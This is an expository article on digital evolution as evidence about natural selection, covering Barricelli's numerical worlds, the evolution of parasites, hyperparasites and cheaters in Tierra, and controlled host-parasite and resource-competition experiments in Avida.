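# Digital evolution and artificial life experiments as evidence about selection

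## What digital evolution is and how its experiments work

Digital evolution is the study of evolution in populations of computer programs, or other digital descriptions, that reproduce, vary and compete. It overlaps with artificial life, which builds lifelike systems to study them, and with evolutionary computation, which uses evolution to solve engineering problems. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, limit the term to cases where both the evolutionary process and the genetic material are digital, which excludes artificial life made from chemicals.

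Biologists study evolution on computers because natural evolution is slow and because all known organisms share one ancestor and one chemistry, which makes it hard to tell which features of evolution are general and which are peculiar to life on Earth. Ofria and Wilke report in *Avida*, their guide to the platform of that name, that 10,000 digital organisms could go through 20,000 generations in a day on a desktop computer of the time, while a similar experiment with bacteria took over a decade. An experimenter can also stop a digital population, read every genome in it, undo a single mutation and restart the population.

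### The three requirements

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) states that a population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold: individuals differ in their characteristics, individuals with different characteristics survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

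Lewontin's account of selection does not refer to genes or cells. One of his examples is RNA replicating in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the ordinary strain doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without anyone scoring the molecules, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA therefore grows over *t* minutes by a factor of 2^(*t*/2.0 − *t*/4.1), which is about 35 after twenty minutes and more than 40,000 after an hour. Lewontin adds that selection does not require scarcity, since two bacterial strains with different division times undergo selection even when food is in excess.

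A computer program can meet all three requirements. Its genome is a sequence of instructions, which the program passes on by copying it to another part of memory. Variation arises if the copying sometimes introduces errors. Some programs reproduce more than others because they need fewer steps to finish a copy, and because memory and processor time are limited. The programs normally run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The experimenter can design the machine's instruction language so that a randomly altered program still runs.

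### Copying and selection

The best-known use of evolution in computing, the genetic algorithm, works differently. As Ofria and Wilke describe it, the algorithm creates random candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps a subset chosen largely by score, and varies the survivors by random changes or recombination. It repeats from the scoring step until a candidate is good enough. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the candidates are controllers for a walking robot. A fitness function, the formula that does the scoring, measures how far the robot walks before it falls, and the algorithm breeds from the controllers that walked farthest. The controllers contain no instructions for reproducing. An outside program copies them, so a mutation can change how the robot walks but not how controllers reproduce.

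A digital organism carries its own copying routine. Mutation can break that routine, speed it up, or make the organism depend on a neighbour's code. The organism's fitness is the expected number of viable offspring it leaves, whether or not anyone calculates it.

Selection is explicit when a score or reward defined by the experimenter determines which variants multiply, and implicit when this depends only on which organisms manage to copy themselves and survive. Lehman and colleagues call explicit selection artificial and implicit selection natural, by analogy with horse breeding and evolution in the wild.

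Thomas Ray, the biologist who built the Tierra system, thought that self-copying made implicit selection possible. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) quotes his argument that without self-copying, the simulator must fix the mechanism of selection in advance, and the organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes the same argument. But Taylor thinks self-copying alone does not allow new kinds of interaction to evolve. In Tierra, the interactions that appeared were ones the instruction language already permitted, such as finding and executing a neighbour's code. Other researchers have objected that the programmer always designs some part of reproduction. Taylor replies that how much the programmer designs depends on how the system represents the boundary between organism and environment. His first point seems more important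 here, because a system without a fitness function still has a designer whose choices limit what selection can find.

An experiment can also combine self-copying with explicit rewards. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began with random 32-byte programs and let self-copying arise through mutation and encounters between pairs of programs, while also setting the programs mathematical tasks. They found that the tasks shaped how the programs copied themselves and that the copying changed the course of problem-solving.

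The conclusions an experiment supports depend on whether selection was explicit or implicit. Suppose organisms evolve to add numbers in a world that rewards adding. The experiment shows that mutation and selection can produce this ability, but not whether it would have spread without the reward. If organisms evolve to exploit their neighbours in a world with no explicit rewards, the advantage must have come from the conditions of the world itself, including any its designer built in without noticing.

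### From Barricelli's numbers to Avida

The idea dates from the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, including any mutations. In his design, the parent machine uses a single description twice. It first follows the description as instructions for building the offspring, then copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it. Von Neumann died in 1957 without running the design on a computer. Taylor observes that he showed how complexity could increase over generations but did not ask what would drive the increase.

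By then Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematical biologist, had run evolution experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to George Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, one began at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, with random numbers from a shuffled deck of cards as the founding population. The world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or occupied by a number. In every generation, a positive number *m* copied itself *m* cells to the right, and a negative number copied itself to the left. When two numbers collided in the same cell, they could produce a third number, which counted as a mutation.

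These numbers reproduced, varied and competed, but Barricelli considered the result a failure. He wrote in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) that the fittest numbers would survive but would never become anything more complex than plain numbers. To add symbiosis, he changed the rules so that a number landing where another had stood in the previous generation could make a further copy, at a distance set by that other number. Groups of numbers now helped each other to reproduce, and some groups persisted as units, which he called symbioorganisms. An association of *n* elements with two possible states each gives selection 2^*n* variants to act on, compared with two for a single element.

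Barricelli reported parasites, self-repair and exchange of material between symbioorganisms. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, describe new replications of his one-dimensional worlds and note that he found worlds with a single uniform rule eventually stopped evolving. He later added explicit selection. When two symbioorganisms were about to reproduce into the same space, the computer decoded each into a strategy for a simple game, Tac Tix, and the winner reproduced. The strategies improved over time.

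His negative result shows that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions, which are enough for it to adapt, without becoming more complex. Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee, who built another early system, similarly concluded in 1970 that variation and natural selection, even within an ecosystem, were "not necessarily sufficient to produce an evolution process".

Present-day digital evolution systems trace back to Core War, a game in which players write short programs that compete for control of a simulated memory. The most successful programs copied themselves, but they could not evolve because their copies were exact. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen built a similar system, Core World, whose copy command sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the intended one. Ofria and Wilke report that the programs seemed to evolve at first, then began to copy code into one another until no proper self-copier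 was left.

A year later, Ray's Tierra kept programs from overwriting each other's memory and removed the oldest programs when space ran out. It was the first such system to sustain an evolving population, and parasites appeared in it. Ray says in *Tierra* that the only clear fitness criterion he imposed was the ability to replicate.

Chris Adami wanted Tierra's organisms to evolve solutions to particular problems, and gave them extra processor time when, for instance, they output the sum of two numbers they had read. In 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began a new platform, Avida. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) placed the organisms on a grid where a birth affects only the immediate neighbours. In Tierra, a successful new program could displace others anywhere in memory almost at once, which Adami and Brown thought made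 populations too uniform. They compared how long genotypes (sets of organisms with identical genomes) lasted in each system. The number of genotypes fell with age *τ* roughly as *τ*^−*D*, with *D* at least 1.6 in Tierra and about 1.14 in Avida, so a larger share of Avida's genotypes reached old age. The two systems differed in more than their geometry, so the comparison doesn't show that the grid alone caused the difference.

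Adami and Brown described their method as "implicit Darwinian selection" but also wrote that the experimenter entirely controls the task the organisms learn. Both descriptions are fair. The organisms copy themselves and no outside program selects among them, but they receive an explicit reward for adding numbers. Avida is still widely used, and the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) lists studies with it on parasites, mutation rates, cooperation and many other subjects.

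### One life cycle in Avida

An Avida organism begins as a genome, typically of 50 to 1,000 instructions, in the memory of its own virtual computer. The memory is circular, so the processor returns to the first instruction after the last. The processor has three registers that hold numbers, two stacks for more storage, and four pointers called heads. The heads mark the current instruction, the place to read from, the place to write to, and the destination of jumps.

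The default language has 26 instructions, all legal in any context, so a mutation can make a program useless but never unreadable to the machine. To jump, the processor searches for a matching pattern of marker instructions rather than going to a numbered position in memory, so an insertion earlier in the genome does not send every later jump to the wrong place. Even a genome of 100 instructions has about 3 × 10^141 possible sequences, far more than any population could try.

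To reproduce, the organism first executes an instruction that adds empty memory after its genome. It then runs a loop around the instruction *h-copy*, which reads one instruction from the parent's code, writes it into the new space and moves both heads forward. When the loop finishes, *h-divide* cuts the copy off as a new organism and resets the parent's processor to its state at birth. Division fails if the parent or the offspring would have fewer than ten instructions, or if the organism has copied into less than half of the offspring's memory.

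Errors come mainly from *h-copy*, which writes a random instruction with a probability that the experimenter sets. The experimenter can also allow insertions and deletions at division, and point mutations during an organism's life. Even without these settings, a parent with a faulty copying loop may skip part of its genome or copy a stretch twice. The software has an option to discard the resulting offspring.

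An Avida world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism. On the standard grid a cell has eight neighbours, while in the "well-stirred" alternative all cells are neighbours. A newborn takes a cell and kills the occupant, which by default is the only way an organism dies. If Avida picks the cell at random from the neighbourhood, about half of all organisms die before they leave any offspring. If it picks the cell with the oldest occupant, evolution goes faster, and on a grid the organism killed is the newborn's parent 40 percent of the time.

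Each organism receives processor time in proportion to a number called its merit, so an organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Every organism receives a base merit and can gain more by reading numbers, performing a computation that the experimenter rewards, and writing out the correct answer. In the default world, the rewarded computations are nine logic operations. Avida checks only the answer, and organisms have evolved many ways of computing it.

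An organism with merit *m* that executes *g* instructions for each offspring reproduces at a rate proportional to *m*/*g*. For example, an organism with a merit of 2 that needs 500 instructions because it also performs a rewarded task reproduces 1.6 times as fast as one with a merit of 1 that needs 400. Selection can therefore act on the same genome implicitly, by favouring a shorter or quicker copying routine, and explicitly, by favouring the tasks on the experimenter's list.

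Rewards take effect only at division, when parent and offspring both receive the new merit. Ofria and Wilke explain that if rewards took effect immediately, a mutant could specialise in tasks, never divide, and take up all the processor time until the population stopped reproducing.

By default, organisms in Avida cannot read or write each other's genomes, so parasites like Tierra's cannot form unless the experimenter enables them. Their absence from an ordinary run is therefore not evidence about evolution.

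Ofria and Wilke argue that work of this kind is a form of experiment in its own right. A conventional simulation in population genetics uses the same assumptions as the mathematics it tests, so it can reveal calculation errors but cannot test those assumptions. In Avida, a genome's rate of reproduction results from running its code rather than being assigned in advance. This is a good argument, but people still choose the instruction language, the rewards and the rules of birth, and a result may depend on any of these choices.

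### Kinds of evidence

Research on digital evolution produces evidence of several kinds, which support different conclusions.

- Observation of a free-running system such as Tierra can show that a behaviour arises without a reward for it. It gives little idea of how often that happens, or of the cause.
- Replicated experiments run many populations that differ in one condition and count the outcomes. A reader may infer that the condition caused the difference, in that system and at those settings.
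- Case reports establish that something happened at least once. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so nobody should read frequencies from them.
- Random starts, in which self-copying programs emerge from random code, show that nobody has to write the first replicator by hand. How easily one appears may depend heavily on the programming language.
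- Long-run measurement tests whether a population keeps producing new adaptations. The answer holds for the measure used and the length of the run.
- Experiments with language models, either as the things that replicate or as the source of new variants, come closest to present AI systems. Their results belong to the particular models and the software around them until others repeat them elsewhere.
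- Theory states what must follow if certain conditions hold. Whether a given population of AI models or agents meets the conditions is a question of fact that theory cannot settle.

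## Observation of a free-running program ecology in Tierra

In the Tierra experiments, Ray placed one self-copying program in an otherwise empty memory, set it no task, and recorded what its descendants did. Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that he had expected to spend years redesigning the system and writing better programs for it. He changed his plans after the first free run, on the night of 3 January 1990. Within hours of its start, some programs were using their neighbours' code to reproduce, and he took two years to describe the early runs.

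Several artificial life researchers had warned Thomas Ray that machine code is brittle, meaning that almost any random change breaks a program. Their warning influenced the language he designed for Tierra.

### The soup and its rules

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) calls Tierra's memory the soup. It holds 60,000 instructions. Each instruction is a pattern of five bits, and all 32 possible patterns are legal, so flipping a bit always turns one legal instruction into another. None of the instructions takes a number as an argument. Core War's language has only about ten commands, but Ray counts some 10^11 distinct instructions in it once the attached numbers are included.

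As in Avida, jumps go to a matching pattern of markers, which Ray calls a template. The markers are two instructions, written here as 0 and 1, that do nothing when executed. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest copy of the complementary pattern, 1110. The search runs outward from the jump up to a limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions, and can extend beyond the organism's own code.

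Each organism in Tierra has its own block of memory and can claim a second block for its offspring. Other organisms cannot overwrite either block, but they can read and execute the code in both.

A routine called the slicer gives each organism in turn a slice of processor time. The experimenter can make the slice proportional to *L*^*p*, where *L* is the organism's size in instructions and *p* is a fixed exponent. Since copying takes roughly ten processor steps per instruction, the number of turns an organism needs to produce one offspring is proportional to *L*/*L*^*p*, or *L*^(1−*p*). Size doesn't affect this number when *p* = 1, but when *p* = 0 every organism gets the same slice, so a program of 45 instructions needs only 56 percent as many turns as a program of 80. *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009), a later study that used Tierra, also describes strong pressure towards small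 size when the exponent is near 0 and none when it is 1.

Another routine, the reaper, starts killing organisms when they fill about 80 percent of the soup. Newborns join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper kills the organism at the top. An organism generally moves up a place when one of its instructions causes an error, and can move down by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to die early. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but leaves its code in place.

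Mutation happens at two main rates. A background process flips one random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions the system executes. Copying errors flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally misfire, for example by adding two instead of one.

The ancestor, the program that starts every ordinary run, has 80 instructions, 48 of which form markers. Ray first wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. It finds the markers at its beginning (1111) and end (1110) and subtracts their addresses to get its size. It then allocates a block of memory of that size, calls a copy procedure marked 1100, and divides. The first offspring takes 839 processor steps and each later one 813. After the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 organisms and their unfinished offspring fill the soup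 to the reaper's threshold.

### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* prints the ancestor's code, so readers can trace a parasite's origin instruction by instruction. Instruction 42 is the third of the four markers that label the copy procedure. Flipping its lowest bit changes the label from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the organism.

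A program born with this change still measures itself by searching forward for 1110, but it finds the altered label at positions 40 to 43 before the true end label at positions 75 to 78. It calculates its size as 45 instead of 80, claims a block of 45 instructions, and copies only instructions 0 to 44 into it. The daughter therefore lacks the working part of the copy procedure, which lies beyond that point. Ray named this daughter 45aaa, after its size and its order of discovery.

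The parasite 45aaa cannot reproduce on its own. It can still measure itself, claim memory and call a copy procedure, but its search for the label 1100 finds no match in its own code. If an ordinary organism lies within the search limit, the search finds that organism's label and the parasite's processor moves there. The neighbour's procedure copies the block specified by the processor's registers, which hold the parasite's address and size. When the copying ends, a return instruction sends the processor back to the parasite, which then divides. The new parasite has the altered label at its end, so it also measures itself as 45 instructions.

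By the listing, the mutant mother depends on a neighbour as well, because the flip removed the only 1100 label in its code.

This mutation occurs fairly often at Ray's settings. The ancestor's genome has 400 bits. With one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, a given bit flips in about one daughter in 5,000 to 12,500, and each daughter takes about 813 executed instructions to produce. Copying errors alone should produce this flip about once in every 4 to 10 million executed instructions, and background mutations add to the rate. Ray reports that parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions.

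The parasite does not directly harm its host. It runs the host's code on the parasite's own processor time, and the host continues to reproduce. But the two compete for space, and the parasite copies itself faster where the slicer favours small programs. Lehman and colleagues call this use of the host's code informational parasitism, to distinguish it from taking processor time, which appeared later.

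### From immunity to cheaters

In some runs, hosts of 79 instructions dominated for long periods, and parasites repeatedly failed to invade. To test whether these hosts were resistant, Ray put the parasite 45aaa into a soup with one 79aab host on each side. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. When he used the ancestor instead of 79aab, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely.

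Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the immunity. Ray tested one of them, 51aao, a direct descendant of 45aaa with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. It coexisted with 79aab, but none of the 14 other genotypes of the same size that he tested could invade, so size alone does not explain its success. Ray did not explain in his early papers how the immunity worked or how parasites got round it. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, adds that parasites can get round it by measuring themselves again before each replication.

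In *immunity*, Ray (1996) published snapshots of one soup in which parasites of size 45 spread among ordinary hosts. Immune hosts of size 79 then increased and pushed the parasites into one end of memory. Ray writes that parasites generally return after a time and that the advantage alternates between hosts and parasites.

Other hosts evolved into hyperparasites. One of them, 80gai, is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions, and Ray identifies two changes that matter. First, the copy procedure ends by jumping to the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning, so a parasite's processor that enters the procedure never returns to the parasite's code. Second, the hyperparasite measures itself again after every replication. When the captured processor runs that code, the hyperparasite's address and size replace the parasite's in its registers. The parasite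 is copied once, and from then on its processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

Hyperparasites can reproduce alone, but they reproduce faster when parasites are present. *hyper-parasites* (Ray, 1996) shows one producing two offspring at once, using its own processor and a captured one. Parasites could die out quickly under these conditions. They took little processor time to copy because they ran another organism's code, but running that code also let hyperparasites capture their processors.

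With the parasites gone, hyperparasites and their close relatives filled the soup. Forms that could reproduce only in groups then appeared, including 61acg. After each replication, an ordinary hyperparasite jumps back to the marker at its beginning to measure itself again. Organism 61acg instead jumps to a marker at its end, and replication fails unless a similar organism sits just before it in memory. With such a neighbour, the jump lands in the neighbour's tail, and the processor runs off the neighbour's end into the beginning of 61acg.

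Ray called these organisms social and gave two reasons for their success. The soup was genetically uniform, so an organism that passed on a neighbour's jump was helping a close relative. Social organisms were also 24 percent smaller than the ancestor, partly because they used markers of three instructions instead of four. Three instructions allow only eight markers, and catching each other's jumps helped the organisms manage with so few. The explanation from size seems better supported, because it follows directly from the code and from a slicer that favoured small programs. Kinship could have mattered too, but testing that would require changing how closely neighbours were related without changing the pressure on size.

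Cheaters could invade the social groups. Ray describes cheaters such as 27aab, which has only 27 instructions and reproduces when it lies between two social organisms. When the processor passes from one social organism to the other, it runs through the cheater's code, which loads the cheater's address and size into the registers. Control then returns to the social organism after the self-measurement step, so the registers keep those values and the social organism's processor copies the cheater.

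The sequence from the ancestor to the cheaters took about a billion executed instructions, or about 17 hours at the speed Ray gives for the larger computers he used.

### Ecological tests with mutation switched off

Because Ray had saved the genomes, he could put chosen organisms together in a new soup. With the mutation rate set to zero, he could watch how existing types affected one another without new types complicating the result.

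Switching off mutation alone did not stop evolution. Parasites copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code between organisms, which produced new genotypes. Ray had not worked out the mechanism, but thought it likely that parasites could not distinguish living organisms from dead code or unfinished offspring. In tests with parasites, he therefore also required organisms to breed true.

Under these conditions the ancestor and 45aaa went through repeated population cycles like those the Lotka-Volterra equations describe for predators and prey. While hosts were common, the parasites multiplied and crowded them out. As hosts became scarce, more and more parasites could not find a copy procedure within the search limit. Their failed calls counted as errors, which moved them up the reaper's queue, and as they died the hosts recovered.

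Ray also tested hosts of different sizes against each other. Hosts of 79 and 80 instructions settled into an exactly repeating cycle. A host of 82 instructions did the same against one of 79 for about 4 million executed instructions, then their numbers fluctuated irregularly without favouring either. A host of 93 instructions died out after about 6 million. A host of 89 instructions, though smaller, lasted less than a million because it needed about 40 percent more processor steps than normal to copy itself, so size was only part of what made a program competitive.

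In an ecological test, Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. He then started the same community with the parasite 45aaa added, and after 30 million instructions he found 16 sizes, including the parasite. The parasite had apparently prevented the smallest hosts from displacing the others. Ray compares it to a keystone species, whose presence allows many competitors to coexist. The comparison is reasonable, and the two runs differed only in whether the parasite was added, but Ray describes only one run of each kind, so chance could account for part of the difference.

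Ray also cut the ancestor by hand into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, each with only part of the code for copying. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. Ray had not seen such a partnership evolve in the soup and did not know whether one ever had.

### Runs that reward small size

Ray compared progress across runs by measuring how far genomes shrank when the slicer favoured small programs. He tried eight mutation rates, each double the one before. At the two highest, where mutation affected every organism or every second organism in each generation, the communities often died out. Among the rates that avoided this risk, genomes shrank fastest when mutation affected one organism in four. The variety of coexisting genome sizes was greatest, and lasted longest, at somewhat lower rates.

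Ray did run replicates in this part of his work. He then repeated the run at one in four, changing only the seed of the random number generator. The programs shrank in every population, but they stopped at different sizes, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions, and did not improve further when he let the runs continue. The smallest program needed 146 processor steps for its first copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor, a 5.75-fold gain.

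### Long runs without selection for size

For his longest runs, Ray set the exponent to 1, so that size made no difference to processor time, and raised the search limit to 10,000 instructions. The runs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions.

At first, organisms 80 to 90 instructions long dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, depending on the run. Then, within 1 or 2 million executed instructions, organisms about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. These larger organisms also had stable periods, in which one or two sizes dominated, separated by periods in which no size did. In the most disordered periods, no organism produced offspring even of its own size. Ray compares the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

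Some of the communities died, two of them shortly after the dominant size rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. In one of these, the last few organisms able to replicate were producing only sterile offspring. Ray attributes these two deaths to the mutation rate, which he had left unchanged while the genomes grew about tenfold. At his usual settings, the ancestor's offspring carry on average 0.03 to 0.08 copying errors, while those of an organism with 700 to 1,400 instructions carry between 0.3 and 1.4. He suggests that probably no genome could breed true with that many errors. Selection had favoured larger genomes, or at least had not prevented them, up to a size at which the population could not maintain itself. Another community died abruptly when Ray raised the mutation rate to a high level.

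Smaller extinctions happened in Tierra without any change in settings. Ray measured the diversity of the soup as −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the soup that each genotype occupies. Diversity rose quickly to a steady level and stayed near it, apart from occasional sharp falls. These falls generally followed the appearance of a very successful new type, often a parasite that could evade its hosts' immunity. Diversity recovered as the descendants of that type diverged.

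Ray examined one organism from the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. Its copying loop copied three instructions on each pass instead of the ancestor's one, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. This reduced how often the organism had to check whether copying had finished and return to the start of the loop. It used six processor steps for each instruction copied, down from the ancestor's ten.

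The same organism had doubled its share of processor time. It contained 36 instructions but claimed a block of 72 for its offspring, and in that run the slicer set each slice equal to the size of the organism's block. Ray had chosen this rule to make size irrelevant, but it measured claimed memory and not working code, so an organism could gain time by claiming space it did not use. No one had set a score for it to exploit, but implicit selection acted on the rule for sharing processor time in the same way that explicit selection acts on a reward.

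### How much of this did the design determine?

Ray had also argued, like Taylor, that a system's design limits which interactions can evolve. Parasitism in Tierra depended on programs being able to execute each other's code and to search for markers inside other organisms. *Tierra's missing neutrality*, an independent analysis of the system, describes this marker matching as the way organisms interact, mostly in pairs. If Ray had prevented programs from executing each other's code, as he prevented them from writing to each other's memory, a program that lost its copy procedure would have left no offspring.

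Ray studied in detail only the ecology of communities in which the slicer favoured small programs. There, losing 35 instructions gives a parasite a large speed advantage, provided it can find a host. That advantage disappears when the slicer's exponent is 1. The arms race is therefore a finding about worlds that reward small size, and Ray's papers do not show how much of it would happen in others.

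The instruction set also markedly affected how evolution proceeded. In later work, Ray compared four sets that differed in how they moved information among the processor's registers and how they addressed those registers. Programs changed gradually in two of the sets and evolved further in the other two, where there were sudden jumps.

Parasites evolved in Tierra although Ray neither wrote one nor rewarded parasitism. He let programs execute each other's code, limited their memory and processor time, and introduced copying errors. The first parasite is weak evidence for the creative power of selection, because a single flipped bit produces it and selection only had to spread it. The hyperparasites are better evidence, because they differ from the ancestor in many instructions and their advantage over parasites depends on two changes that work together.

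It is unclear how typical Ray's sequence from parasites to cheaters was. In his 1994 summary, he writes that immunity evolved "in some runs" and hyperparasites "sometimes", but he does not say how often each step occurred. The replicates with different random seeds were used to study genome size, not this sequence. *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* also lists parasitism and hyperparasitism among the strategies that evolve in Tierra, which suggests that neither was limited to Ray's first runs, but it gives no frequency either.

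The names also involve some interpretation. Ray, a tropical ecologist, noted that biologists with other training would probably have noticed other things. "It seems that what we see is what we know," he wrote. This matters little for the parasites and hyperparasites, because the code shows whose instructions run and whose genome gets copied. It matters more for words such as "social", which suggests that kinship is the cause when the code does not establish this. Tierra recorded whether an organism had used another's code but not whose, so *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* reconstructed who affected whom by running organisms against each other in pairs, which produced about 1,000 food webs from each Tierra run.

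Replicated experiments with controls are needed to determine how often parasites, defences and cheaters evolve, and how parasites affect their hosts. Other researchers later ran such experiments, mainly in Avida.

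## Controlled experiments on parasites, hosts and competitors

In Avida, an experimenter can measure how parasites affect their hosts' evolution by comparing populations that start from the same ancestor and differ only in whether they contain parasites.

### How infection works in Avida

Luis Zaman added parasites to Avida. Each parasite is a self-copying program with its own genome but no cell or processor. It runs inside a host and takes part of the host's processor time, usually 80 percent. Tierra's first parasites used their hosts' code instead of their hosts' processor time.

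A parasite can infect a host only if they perform at least one of the same logic operations, though their code for it can differ. For example, a parasite that performs NOT and AND can infect a host that performs NOT, but a host that performs only OR is resistant to it. Hosts perform these operations to obtain resources, and doing so also exposes them to infection.

According to *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity* (2022), a later study with Avida, the parasite's offspring goes to a random cell and dies unless that cell contains a susceptible, uninfected host. A host that reproduces while infected loses its parasite.

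### Populations with and without parasites

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 host populations that evolved with parasites and 50 that evolved without them. Every population began with a single host that could perform only NOT. To reproduce, a host had to perform at least one of nine operations, and harder operations brought no extra reward.

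The only logic instruction in the instruction language is NAND, so organisms have to build every other logic operation from it. Zaman and colleagues therefore measured an operation's complexity by the minimum number of NAND steps it needs. NOT needs one step, and the hardest operation, EQU, which tests whether two bits are equal, needs five. The shortest program for EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must work together.

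The runs lasted 500,000 updates, or about 8,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. During one update, each organism executes 30 instructions on average. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

Complexity also rose a little without parasites. Zaman and colleagues explain this as a random walk with a lower limit. A host simpler than the ancestor could not feed itself, so random change from there could only increase complexity. They also repeated the 50 runs with parasites and removed the parasites halfway. These hosts ended up simpler than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that had never had any.

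### What the parasites changed

Zaman and colleagues argue that an arms race, in which each side develops ever more extreme traits, can't fully explain such results, although biologists often explain them that way. A harder operation doesn't in itself protect a host, since a parasite that performs EQU infects an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. Hosts and parasites could have alternated between two easy operations forever. The first new operation that hosts evolved was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT.

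They attribute this to the parasite population's "memory" of earlier hosts. Individual parasites often performed four or five operations, while most hosts performed one. A host that returned to an abandoned operation therefore met parasites that could still infect it. Hosts did better with an operation that few parasites performed, and once hosts had used the easy operations, most of the remaining ones were hard.

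In one experiment, researchers removed the host and parasite populations and kept only the sequence of defence and counter-defence. They picked one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect that host, and so on for up to 50 rounds. Without a diverse parasite population, little preserved a record of earlier host defences. In the 56 series that reached 50 rounds, the hosts were no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites.

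Two further treatments kept a diverse parasite population but stopped it from responding to the hosts. In the "frozen" treatment, every newborn parasite received a random genome from the set present halfway through an original run. In the "replay" treatment, the set changed every 1,000 updates to follow the original run. Hosts in both treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve in response.

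The frozen treatment is better evidence that this response matters, because only 3 of its 49 runs lost their parasites. In the replay treatment, 30 host populations drove their parasites extinct, and hosts that spent part of a run without parasites would probably have ended up simpler anyway.

Parasites also changed how easily hosts could adapt. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host genome from each population and tested every possible change to a single instruction. Changes that switched a host from one operation to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller but still clear when they compared hosts that performed identical operations. Lineages that could switch quickly were more likely to survive the next parasite, even though selection can't favour a genome for its future usefulness. Parasites may be only one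 of several causes of this flexibility, since *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* studies how it evolves in Avida under changing environments.

### Do antagonists raise complexity in general?

The effect depends heavily on how the experiment ties infection to tasks. A host that performs several operations can be infected by more parasites, so hosts tend to perform one at a time. The ancestor performs one of the two simplest operations, so almost any other operation is harder. Under these rules, hosts that keep switching operations to escape their parasites will tend to become more complex. The controls varied the parasites in several ways but kept the same infection rule.

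In one control, Zaman and colleagues started further populations with hosts and parasites that performed only EQU. Host complexity at first fell rapidly in the presence of parasites, because hosts could escape quickly by performing simpler operations. It then levelled off well above the level in populations without parasites. In this experiment, parasites reliably pushed hosts towards operations that few parasites performed. This can raise or lower complexity, depending on which operations those are.

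Other systems with different rules give different results. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) points out that parasitism in Tierra made programs shorter, not more complex. In Stringmol, programs copy whatever other programs bind to them, and a parasite only has to get itself copied. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* uses Stringmol to study how complexity can evolve at the expense of copying speed. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a related effect in laboratory experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* and a virus that infects it. The result supports the idea that coevolution opens new evolutionary routes, though new abilities need not be more complex.

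Recent work changes what antagonists compete for. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), acting, stealing and overwriting all use energy from the same local supply. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) studies adversarial evolution in Core War using programs written by language models.

### Competition for several resources

A population can split into several types even without parasites. Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, supplied a well-stirred population of 3,000 organisms with nine resources, one for each logic operation. In earlier Avida experiments, the reward for an operation stayed the same however many organisms performed it, but here it shrank as organisms used up the corresponding resource. A rare ability therefore brought a larger reward than a common one, an effect called negative frequency-dependent selection.

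Chow and colleagues varied the inflow of resources over six orders of magnitude, with 25 populations at each rate. Since the organisms reproduce asexually, they defined a species as a cluster of closely related organisms. The number of species was highest at intermediate inflow, with an average of about 3.5 when 10 units of each resource arrived per update. The most in any population was six.

When resource inflow was very low, a new operation used more processor time than its reward was worth, and organisms lived on the basic energy that all received. At very high inflow, the resources tied to the simplest operations could support the whole population. Rare types then no longer had an advantage, and the fastest-growing type took over.

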